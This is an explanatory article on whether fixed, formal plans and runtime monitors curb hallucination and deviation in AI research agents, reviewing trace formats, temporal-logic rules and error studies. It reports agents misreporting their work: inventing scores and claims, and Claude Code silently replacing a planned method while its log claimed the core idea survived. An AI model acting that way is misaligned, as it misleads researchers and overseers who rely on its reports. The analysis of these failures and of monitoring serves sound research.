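# Do fixed formal plans reduce hallucination and deviation in AI research agents?

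## What is an agent's research plan, and what makes it fixed or formal?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans and carries out an investigation by calling tools such as literature search, code execution or laboratory software. Its research plan sets out the steps from a question to a report, including which data to load, which models to train and what to compare. Agents sometimes invent steps, skip steps, or run an easier experiment than the planned one without saying so. One proposed remedy is to fix the plan before work begins, write it in a notation that software can check, and test the plan or each action against explicit rules. These are separate choices, and an experiment on one does not necessarily provide evidence about the others.

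### Agents, tool calls and traces

The language model inside an agent only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude AI models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The model can then emit a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the operation (a database query, a file write, a training script) and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either emits another call or writes its final answer.

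An agent is this arrangement run in a loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those in which the developer's code sets the path in advance. Fixing an agent's plan makes the agent more like a workflow.

The common design for the loop comes from *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, which changes nothing outside its own context, then writes an action and reads the result, called an observation. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes this cycle as repeating until the model emits a finishing action with its answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A ReAct loop needs no plan, since the model picks each action after seeing the previous result.

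The ordered record of the calls in one run is the trace. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking the procedures of agents, write each entry as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$$

where $n_i$ is the tool's name, $a_i$ the arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position in the run. The model's thoughts are not in the trace, and the results come from software outside the model. An agent therefore cannot get a training run into the trace by claiming that it happened. (It can write a script that prints an invented number, which is a harder case.) Logs and code expose some scientific faults far better than the finished paper does, according to earlier work that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reviews. Among those faults are data leakage, where test data slips into training, and choosing which results to keep after seeing them.

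### From question to report

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most research agents share. The agent first breaks the objective into sub-tasks. It then writes code, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reads the error messages and tries again. Next it turns the logs, plots and sources into a narrative, and finally a reviewer agent criticises the draft. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) divides the work into more stages, including a separate one for building baselines and ablations, which are reruns with one component removed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu, Clune and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that does everything from generating ideas to reviewing its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a major machine-learning conference's workshop,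 which accepts 70 percent of submissions.

Research agents vary a lot in how much of the plan they have to supply. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people start The AI Scientist with a topic or a code template, data-to-paper with a dataset and a goal, and ScientistTwo with a problem from a published paper and its datasets and metrics.

The reviewer at the end of the pipeline is a weak safeguard. Rasheed and colleagues point out that it often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it tests whether the draft is consistent with itself and can miss that the experiment was the wrong one. Checks from outside the pipeline find many problems. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent receives a scientific paper and must produce a follow-up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers for this benchmark, and that a language-model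 judge passed only 21 on research integrity. Among other things, the judge looked for the saved output behind each number and compared the code with the method described in the paper. The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses one criterion.

### A small experiment with three rules

Take an experiment with five steps:

1. Load a dataset of 10,000 records.
2. Train a baseline model three times, with three random seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices).
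3. Train a modified model with the same three seeds.
4. Score both models on held-out data, a separate file that neither has seen.
5. Report the difference.

Three rules protect the result.

- **The held-out rule:** no tool call reads the held-out data before the scoring step. An agent that adjusts its model to the held-out data no longer has a test on new data.
- **The same-inputs rule:** both models get the same data and the same seeds. Otherwise the difference may come from the data or from luck.
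- **The grounding rule:** every reported number appears in a tool result. This applies to the difference in step 5 as well, so a tool has to do the subtraction.

Agents can keep large numbers of the records that a grounding rule needs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which agents recorded the output file that each of 1.92 million numbers in their papers came from.

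A specification is a set of formal rules that a plan or trace must satisfy. The three rules above are only a draft of one, because they are written in English. A specification is different from a plan. For example, an agent that trains the modified model before the baseline departs from the plan's five steps but breaks none of the rules.

Suppose the third training run of the modified model crashes, but the agent invents a plausible third score and reports a three-seed average anyway. That score is a hallucinated step, meaning an action, input, result or claim that the agent presents as real without any basis in the task or the trace. The grounding rule flags it because no tool result contains the number.

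Or suppose training runs out of memory, so the agent trains the modified model on only 1,000 records. Every call took place and every number came from a tool, but the comparison now mixes the effect of the modification with the effect of a tenfold cut in data. This is a harmful deviation, a departure of the trace from the plan, and it breaks the same-inputs rule. If the agent cuts the data for both models, it breaks no rule, and you can detect the change only by comparing the number of records used with the plan's figure of 10,000.

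Some deviations do no harm. For example, the agent could solve the same memory problem by passing half as many records through the model at once and combining two passes before each update. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with an image experiment. Shrinking the pictures from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 changes the experiment, while using smaller micro-batches leaves the input data unchanged. An extra call that lists the dataset's column names before training is also harmless.

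Real cases often combine a deviation with a hallucination. Rasheed and colleagues describe a run of The AI Scientist whose plan specified cross-validation, which splits the data into *k* parts and tests on each in turn, with several values of *k*. Later code edits left only one value in use, which was a deviation, but the resulting paper still described testing several, which was a hallucination. Yu and colleagues use "methodological hallucination" for silent violations of an experiment's constraints that leave the code running normally, so their term doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

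Four measures recur in the research on such runs, and an agent can easily do well on one and poorly on another. Plan adherence is how far the trace contains the planned steps in the planned order. Conformance is the share of runs with no violation of the specification. Grounding is whether the claims in an answer appear in the agent's tool results. Task success is whether the final result passes the benchmark's test, regardless of how the agent reached it. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the difference between grounding and success with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs gave the same answer and count as successes, but the agent searched and read the files in only one of them. In the other it retrieved nothing and answered from memory, so that answer was not grounded.

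### Fixed is not the same as formal

A plan is fixed if it is complete before execution starts and does not change afterwards. A plan is formal if it is written in a notation with an exact meaning, so that software can check it or run it. The five numbered sentences above can be fixed, but they are not formal, because software cannot tell from the words "train a baseline model" whether a run that stopped halfway counts.

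*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) isolates the timing of planning. Its "predefined" plan is fixed, while its "sequential" plan goes one step at a time and lets the agent rewrite the remaining steps after each result. A plan can also be formal but revisable. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework whose plans are formal enough for an automated verifier to test them before any tool runs, yet in customer-service conversations it generates a new plan at every turn. A finding that agents do better with replanning is therefore evidence against fixed plans, but not against formal ones.

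### What formal plans look like

SOTERIA writes a plan as a state machine with conditions on its transitions. Each state is a stage of the procedure, each transition performs at most one action, and a condition on the data collected so far (a guard) determines which transition may fire. In a simplified notation of that kind, the small experiment looks like this:

```
LOAD:      data = load("records.csv")
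           if rows(data) == 10000: goto BASELINE
           else: goto STOP
BASELINE:  base = train("baseline", data, seeds=[1,2,3])
           if completed(base) == 3: goto MODIFIED
           else: goto STOP
MODIFIED:  mod = train("modified", data, seeds=[1,2,3])
           if completed(mod) == 3: goto SCORE
           else: goto STOP
SCORE:     result = score(base, mod, "heldout.csv")
           goto REPORT
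```

The plan's text now shows the same-inputs rule, because `data` and the seeds are identical in the two training calls. The plan also determines that execution stops when the third run crashes. To reason about such a plan, a verifier also needs a tool contract for each tool, which states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it returns. For `train`, the contract might require a non-empty dataset before the call and guarantee at most one finished model per seed after it.

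A temporal-logic rule is a different kind of object. It lists no steps and only restricts the order of events in a trace. Elkoussy and Perez give the example

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point in the trace" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at this point or a later one". Every search must eventually lead to a citation. The held-out rule takes the form

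$$(\neg\,\text{openHeldOut})\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{score}$$

that is, no call opens the held-out file until a scoring call occurs, if one ever does. Elkoussy and Perez also have a grounding rule, $\forall e \in \text{ent}(a),\ e \in \text{out}(\tau)$: every identifier, file path or number $e$ in the answer $a$ must be among the items that the tools returned in the trace $\tau$.

The third format is the experiment contract, a structured list of the data, method, baselines, metrics and outputs that an experiment must have. Yu and colleagues give one for reproducing a paper on document retrieval. It names two datasets, a keyword-search baseline and three metrics, and limits the work to 18 hours of GPU time. One metric has an expected value of 0.78 and an acceptable range of 0.73 to 0.80. A contract for the small experiment would list the 10,000 records, the two models, the three seeds, the scoring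 metric and the difference to report. These contracts are only partly formal. Software can count records, but Yu and colleagues rely on a language model to judge one of the retrieval contract's failure conditions, an "incorrect evaluation setup".

### Advisory, checked and executed plans

The same plan can constrain an agent loosely or tightly, depending largely on the executor, the part of the system that carries out the plan. The executor may be a model or ordinary software.

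An advisory plan is text in the model's context that the model can ignore. Oota and colleagues test this by giving a plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. A formal plan can also be advisory. SOTERIA normally shows its plan to the model as a flowchart of the remaining steps, but the model can still call any tool.

With a checked plan, software called a runtime monitor compares each proposed call with the plan or the specification before the call runs. SOTERIA's monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the resulting trace would break any rule. In the small experiment, it would block an attempt to open `heldout.csv` during training.

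Checking an agent's actions against rules can allow steps that checking them against the plan would block. He and colleagues describe a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The lookup is not in the cancellation plan, but the monitor allows it because reading a reservation violates no rule. SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which blocks the lookup because it permits only the transitions that the plan contains at the current state. Strict mode would also block the call that lists column names, so it prevents harmless deviations as well as harmful ones.

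In an executed plan, ordinary software controls the order of the steps. A script calls `load`, then `train`, then `train` again, and uses the model only to produce the content of a step, such as the code of the modified model or the wording of the report. Oota and colleagues build similar executors. The model declares a type of plan, and a fixed lookup sends the task to a program that enforces the order of work for that type. SOTERIA's strict mode comes close to an executed plan, though the model still proposes every call.

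Developers often describe such systems as deterministic. This is accurate for the order of steps, since the software makes the same transitions when given the same results, but the model's output within a step can still vary. SOTERIA's plan language even has an action that lets the model do open-ended reasoning as long as the output meets a condition, for instance that the model selects at least one flight and that every selected flight has enough seats. Many different outputs meet a condition like that. Two runs of the small experiment can pass through the same five stages in the same order while the model writes two different versions of the modified training code, only one of which beats the baseline. Using three seeds does not prevent this, because they control the random choices of the training program and not those of the model that wrote it.

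## How do research agents go wrong, and why is a fixed plan proposed as a remedy?

Whether a fixed plan helps an agent depends on which errors agents make and when they make them. Several groups have examined traces of unreliable runs to find out. Most of the models they studied date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems probably have lower error rates, but the kinds of error are more likely to have stayed the same.

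### What deep research agents get wrong

A deep research agent searches the web over many rounds and writes a report with citations. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six of these agents in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*: the commercial Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok agents, and an open-source one from Salesforce. They divided each run into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, broke the text into individual claims and actions, and used a pipeline of language models to check each one. The part of the pipeline that verifies claims was right 95.2 percent of the time on one standard fact-checking dataset and 87.3 percent on another.

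They sort the errors into four classes:

- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that none of its retrieved sources supports (fabrication), or cites the wrong source for a claim (misattribution).
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence and then fails to use it.
- **Intent:** the agent takes an action that departs from the user's question, or ignores one of the question's restrictions.
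- **Propagation:** the agent takes an action that looks reasonable but rests on an earlier hallucinated claim.

Intent hallucination is the class closest to planning. Its score is

$$\mathcal{H}_I = \frac{d}{n} + \frac{m}{q}$$

The left-hand fraction is the share of the agent's actions ($d$ out of $n$) that deviate from the user's question. (This is deviation from the question and not from a plan.) For the right-hand fraction, Zhan and colleagues split the question into sub-queries, each of which is a single restriction, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs. The fraction is the share of sub-queries ($m$ out of $q$) that no action addressed. Suppose a question has eight restrictions, and the agent takes 40 actions, one of them off the point, and ignores two restrictions. Its score is 1/40 + 2/8 = 0.275. The sum can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, and the two parts are more informative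 separately:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Deviating actions | Neglected sub-queries | Actions built on a hallucination | Ignored evidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
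| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

Grok's row has gaps because its web interface doesn't show its planning. These rates are not typical of everyday use, because Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 tasks to provoke hallucination. They kept 75 questions on which two other agents had hallucinated heavily and added 25 that they had altered to have no answer.

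The comparison between columns is more useful than the absolute numbers. Agents seldom stray from the question and much more often leave out part of it, although the two rates are nearly equal for OpenAI's agent. In every system, more than a fifth of claims have a grounding problem. A plan can list restrictions that an agent would otherwise forget, but it's much less clear how a plan would stop an agent from misreporting its sources.

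Errors also tend to start early. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had a larger share late in the run. For the 50 questions with short, checkable answers, Zhan and colleagues looked for the earliest error behind each wrong answer. In most agents, that error was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary.

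They suspect that the workflow is to blame as well as the model. When they replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, late-stage propagation fell only from 43.4 to 42.7 percent. A test of one agent on 20 questions is weak evidence, but it is a reason to look for remedies in how an agent organises its work.

### How hard it is to find the bad step

Correcting an agent in the middle of a run requires finding the step that went wrong. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can do this. They collected 693 traces from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps per trace. Of these traces, 443 end in a plausible but wrong answer. They count all 443 as hallucinations, so their use of the term covers ordinary arithmetic mistakes as well as steps with no basis in the trace.

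For each wrong answer, they define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}$$

Here $y(\tau)$ is the answer that the run $\tau$ produced, $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run as it would have continued with step $t$ corrected. Ten graduate-level annotators labelled the traces, using solution paths that two language models had drafted from the known answer. When a bad step passed on an earlier error, they traced the error back to its source. Even with the correct answer available, the annotators agreed on the responsible step only 77.9 percent of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

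Language models do much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 13 models when it saw the whole trace at once, and it found the responsible step in 41.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. GPT-5 improved from 32.7 to 42.7 percent when it read the trace one step at a time, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6 percent on them.

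GPT-5's accuracy also fell with length, from 40.3 percent on traces of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on traces of eleven or more, and a research project takes many more steps than that. Liu and colleagues had excluded the traces on which four model judges fully agreed, so these figures understate how models would do on an ordinary mix. The drop still explains some of the appeal of formal checks, because software can compare a tool call's arguments with the planned values as well at step 500 as at step 5.

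Agents often fail after evidence of the error has already appeared in the trace. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on web research questions. The original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it.

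### Four attempts to write a paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe what goes wrong in full research projects. They built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to handle the stages from idea to paper outline. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments from a plan file with step-by-step tasks. The plan existed before the work began, but no software made Claude Code follow it.

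Three of the four projects failed:

- **Coordination between unfamiliar agents:** this reinforcement-learning project failed during execution. The agent squeezed a complex design into one file and produced what its own notes called an "MVP-skeleton implementation". It also kept going back to an outdated software library after instructions to use another.
- **Planning in a random world (WM-1):** this project failed at evaluation, after the agent had replaced the planned method.
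- **A new training signal for world models (WM-2):** this one also failed at evaluation, because of a faulty plan and faulty code.
- **Detecting jailbreaks:** this project studied prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules, and it succeeded. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 others out of 254.

WM-1 shows best how an agent ends up running a different experiment from the planned one. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent can try out actions. The plan was to combine a world model that represents chance with a tree search, a method that looks ahead through branching sequences of actions. Training would adjust both together, so that the world model became accurate about whatever mattered for the search. It went as follows:

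1. Claude Code built the components, but it simplified how the model updates its internal state and got the mathematics wrong, so the matrices had mismatched shapes.
2. The planner could handle only one state at a time, while the training loop supplied states in batches. This multiplied the work, and after an hour the run had completed less than 1 percent of its training steps.
3. The run hit the time limits of the cloud service. Claude Code treated the slowness as a bug in the method, and did not find a way around the time limits.
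4. It rewrote the training script around actor-critic learning, a standard and simpler technique in which one network picks actions and another scores them. The differentiable tree search, which was the point of the experiment, was gone. Claude Code's log claimed that the rewrite had "preserved the project's core 'joint optimization' idea".
5. A separate agent that evaluated the output noticed the change. It called the method's name a "misnomer" and asked for transparent documentation of how the code had evolved.

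Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. When an agent runs into technical difficulty, it moves step by step toward something simpler and more familiar that still looks like the planned work. Implementation drift overlaps with the silent violations that Yu and colleagues call methodological hallucinations. The evaluating agent described the switch as "pragmatic and technically sound" and objected mainly to the labelling.

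Holding Claude Code to the plan would not have made WM-1 succeed. At the observed speed, the full run would have taken more than 100 hours, and the plan allowed six hours on one GPU. The plan also included a needless search-depth setting of 50,000, and the team ran the experiment with a single random seed. The test environment, a simple grid game, was so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided nearly every catastrophe, so the comparison couldn't have favoured either one. If Claude Code had followed the plan strictly, the run would have timed out, which would still have been a failure but a more honest outcome than the misleading result.

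The WM-2 plan had a deeper flaw: it told the agent to train on a fixed set of recorded frames, but the baseline, Dreamer, has to learn by interacting with its environment. The code then fed the baseline zeros in place of rewards, and another line kept the new training signal from reaching the model. The baseline finished 95 percent below its published performance. Only some of this is drift, because an agent could have carried out every planned step in order and still have fed the baseline zeros.

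The successful project also complicates the case for fixed plans. Its original hypotheses predicted that semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning over repeated samples, would detect jailbreaks better than a simpler baseline, but it didn't. An agent then turned the project into a study of why the measure fails, and the new first hypothesis predicted that semantic entropy would do worse than simple baselines. A strictly fixed plan would have ended with the original negative result. But an agent that rewrites its hypotheses after seeing results can make almost any outcome look like a successful prediction. In this project, however, the published abstract includes the original expectation and its failure, and several of the new hypotheses required further tests, such as tests with paraphrased prompts.

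Four projects, each tried once or twice, are too few to show how common these problems are. Humans also chose the ideas and ended most of the failed experiments. The study is more useful as an account of how drift happens.

### Failures that recur across benchmarks

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 benchmark and audit papers and groups the reported failures into six clusters: bad tool calls, plans that violate constraints, declining performance over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, security failures, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves.

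Agents invent function names and arguments in tool calls. When a request lacks a required value, they tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found similar behavior in 900 traces of office-type tasks, where models replaced a missing item with one that looked close enough. A research agent with this habit might swap an unavailable dataset for another.

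Agents satisfy a plan's constraints much more easily one at a time than all together. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips, only 0.6 percent of GPT-4's final plans succeeded. Web agents' success rates fall from 40–50 percent to below 10 percent when the same task sits inside a longer history of interaction. The agents fail mostly because they lose track of the objective and get stuck in loops, even though the information they need is still in the context.

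The review is narrative, and many of its figures come from models that are several generations old. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding tasks have improved a lot. The review is still useful because teams working on unrelated benchmarks kept finding the same few problems.

### The case for fixing the plan

Many of a research agent's errors happen in the middle of a long run, when the agent is free to choose its next step and its original instructions are far back in the context. A fixed plan reduces that freedom by setting some of the steps in advance.

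Agents lost track of early instructions in Trehan and Chopra's projects. The coding agent made up its own hyperparameters (training settings) instead of looking up the ones in the plan. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files and forgot the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on a related problem, in which models kept a written count of their steps while processing something at each one. Extra blocks of text in the context hurt the count far more than they hurt the processing. An agent with that weakness could do each step well and still lose its place in the plan.

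Storing the plan in a file and having software track the current step avoids this problem. A plan that is only text in the model's context still has it, even if the plan is called "fixed", so this argument supports checked and executed plans much more than advisory ones.

A second argument for a fixed plan is that the agent can't choose the metric, baseline or number of seeds to suit the outcome if the plan names them before any results exist. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. Trehan and Chopra's agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures and called modest results the "first ever" of their kind, partly because the evaluating agent read an earlier agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs. A fixed plan prevents an agent from changing the criteria for success, but catching exaggerated claims takes a separate check against the logs.

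The argument for a formal plan is that software can test it before the agent spends money or damages anything. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, stronger reasoning models raised the success rate on TravelPlanner to about 10 percent, and adding external formal verifiers and critics raised it to about 65 percent, the best configuration in their review. Trips suit this approach unusually well because a budget or a date is easy to write as a rule. In WM-1, a formal check could have compared the measured training speed with the six-hour budget, but a rule for deciding whether a grid game is difficult enough to separate two methods would have been much harder to write.

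### How errors compound

The best-known argument for checking agents is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

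$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The agent's chance of success falls to one half after about 14 steps when $p = 0.95$, and after about 69 steps when $p = 0.99$. Small gains in reliability per step therefore let the agent handle much longer tasks.

For a research run of 20 steps at 95 percent reliability,

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now add checks that catch and repair 80 percent of errors. The failure rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and

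$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The jump from 36 to 82 percent depends heavily on the word "repair". A monitor that blocks a bad tool call has caught an error, but the agent may have no better idea of what to do next. The table compares a few cases under the same assumptions:

| Checks on a 20-step run | Finishes correctly | Finishes with a hidden error | Stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 64% | 0% |
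| Catch and repair 80% of errors | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Catch 80% of errors, but only stop the run | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| Can see only half of the errors, and repair 80% of those | 54% | 46% | 0% |

Checks that only stop the run don't produce more successes, but they cut the share of runs that end in a wrong result from 64 to 8 percent, which may matter more for scientific work. The table leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly blocks one correct step in a hundred, it interrupts about 18 percent of 20-step runs that would otherwise have had no errors.

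All of this assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors break the assumption in several ways.

Tasks differ in difficulty. If half of an agent's tasks have 99 percent reliability per step and the other half have 91 percent, the average is 95 percent. The agent completes 82 percent of its 20-step runs on the easy tasks and 15 percent on the hard ones, or 48 percent overall, compared with 36 percent if every step had 95 percent reliability. Checks then help mostly on the hard tasks, provided they can detect the kinds of errors that occur there. Data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggest that successes do cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected under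 independence.

This clustering also makes it hard to tell from success rates whether errors become more or less likely during a run. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He later concluded that the risk falls as the task proceeds. Zhao shows that the usual curves of success rate against task length can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the longer tasks that an agent still completes are increasingly the easy ones.

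Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn it receives the next word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. When they inserted wrong totals into the history, models without a reasoning stage made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. Where it does occur, correcting errors quickly matters more than it would if errors were independent, because an error left in the context leads to more.

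The same experiment weakens one version of the case for fixed plans, because having the right plan didn't make the models carry it out correctly. They received a perfect plan one word at a time, and most did the first step almost flawlessly, but the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, still fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning models did much better, and GPT-5 could execute 2,176 such steps in a single turn. If simple slips are now rare in reasoning models, most of the remaining errors in research are probably errors of judgement, which are harder to write rules against.

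Broader measurements give mixed results on how success falls as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to 10,664 runs and found that the $p^t$ pattern fit better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success across 23,392 runs fell faster than independent errors would predict. Average success dropped from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1 percent on very long ones. The paper attributes the faster drop to agents' tendency to stick with a wrong hypothesis. So $p^t$ is a reasonable first estimate for a long series of similar steps, but the steps in a research project are rarely so similar.

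### Which of these errors a fixed plan can reach

A fixed plan is most promising as a remedy for neglected restrictions. If the question's restrictions are listed and the plan is formal, software can confirm that a step addresses each one. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this check would have covered the 4 to 28 percent of sub-queries that agents overlooked. The check works only if the list is complete. Agents often leave a restriction out of the plan itself. The plan still runs without it, and locking the plan makes the omission permanent.

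A fixed plan could also reduce implementation drift if something enforces it. A monitor could have blocked Claude Code from starting training with a script that wasn't in the WM-1 plan. It's less certain that the monitor could have detected a script with the right name but the wrong algorithm. Checking the order of steps doesn't reveal this error, which WM-1's evaluating agent found only by comparing what the code did with the hypothesis.

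Software can reject a tool call that names a nonexistent function or contains an argument of the wrong type, but it can accept an invented value that is plausible. Structure can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In one category of a function-calling benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues review, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in a dedicated function-calling mode, compared with 21 with ordinary prompting.

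A fixed plan does little to prevent fabricated claims. An agent can search in the planned order, read every planned source and still write a summary that none of them supports. Catching that requires a grounding rule, which a developer can add with or without a fixed plan. Ignored evidence is just as hard for a plan to fix. Zhan and colleagues found that agents make the most use of what they retrieve early and often neglect better evidence that arrives later. A plan that doesn't allow for unexpected findings could reinforce this habit. The Gemini agent also correctly rejected none of the 25 impossible questions, and a fixed plan helps with those only if it includes a branch for giving up.

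The plan itself can also be wrong. If that happens in one project out of five, the 82 percent from the earlier calculation falls to 65 percent, however well the checks work during the run. Faulty plans may be the most common problem. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so an agent that went back to an earlier checkpoint would have repeated it. But they list task contracts, fixed at the start, among the controls that would have helped in most of the failures. This list rests on a model's judgements, not on tests of the controls. It suggests that it may be safer to fix the requirements an experiment has to meet than the steps for meeting them.

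## Do agents follow a plan that is only written in their instructions?

The easiest way to give an agent a plan is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before its task. The model can depart from the plan at any point, as Claude Code did in WM-1. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this across 16,991 traces. It was the first large-scale test of whether programming agents follow written plans.

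The agents in the study repair software and do no research. Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run a project's code. The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 bug reports and similar requests from real open-source projects, and a repair succeeds if the corrected code passes the benchmark's tests. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

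- **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
- **Reproduction:** write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- **Patch:** edit the code to fix the bug.
- **Validation:** run the reproduction test again and write further tests of the patch.

Software repair is easier to study than research because tests show whether the agent succeeded and one plan suits almost every task. Still, reproducing a bug is a bit like training a baseline. Both delay the main work and help only later, so an agent that skips one might well skip the other. But a research agent usually has no test suite to check its final result, so its shortcuts are less likely to show up as failures.

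Four models attempted the bugs: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Each worked under eight settings. One used the standard plan and one used no plan. Five changed the standard plan by leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a summary of the changes, or putting the patch before reproduction. In the last setting, SWE-agent repeated the standard plan every five steps. People wrote all of these plans, whereas Oota and colleagues examined whether a ReAct loop keeps the structure of a plan that the model wrote itself.

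### Scoring a trace against the plan

Software first labels each action in the trace with a phase. Let $P$ be the set of phases in the plan and $T$ the set of phases in the trace. Liu and colleagues then calculate three measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{|P|} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup T|}$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. For order, $L$ is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right sequence relative to each other. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. The overall adherence score (Liu and colleagues call it plan compliance) is the geometric mean:

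$$\text{adherence} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits has done two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, but the missing phases can't count towards $L$, so its order score is also 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. Its adherence is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

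One agent in the study started writing a reproduction test at step 1 and didn't begin navigating the code until step 5. It patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Three of the four phases are in sequence, so its order score is 0.75. With full coverage and fidelity, its adherence score is 0.91, even though the early test was largely wasted effort and the agent failed to fix the bug. Unlike an average, a temporal-logic rule could be used to identify which ordering error occurred.

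The adherence score counts a skipped phase twice, in coverage and in order, so an agent that skips one of the four phases scores 0.83. The score also penalises running the project's existing tests, although this is good practice. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs those tests gets a fidelity of 4/5 and an adherence of 0.93.

A bigger limitation is that the labels record the type of work, not its quality, so high adherence here means only that the agent went through the planned kinds of activity. A validation phase with a useless test counts as much as one with a good test. The score would therefore miss most of what happened in WM-1, where the agent still trained and evaluated a model but had changed the method.

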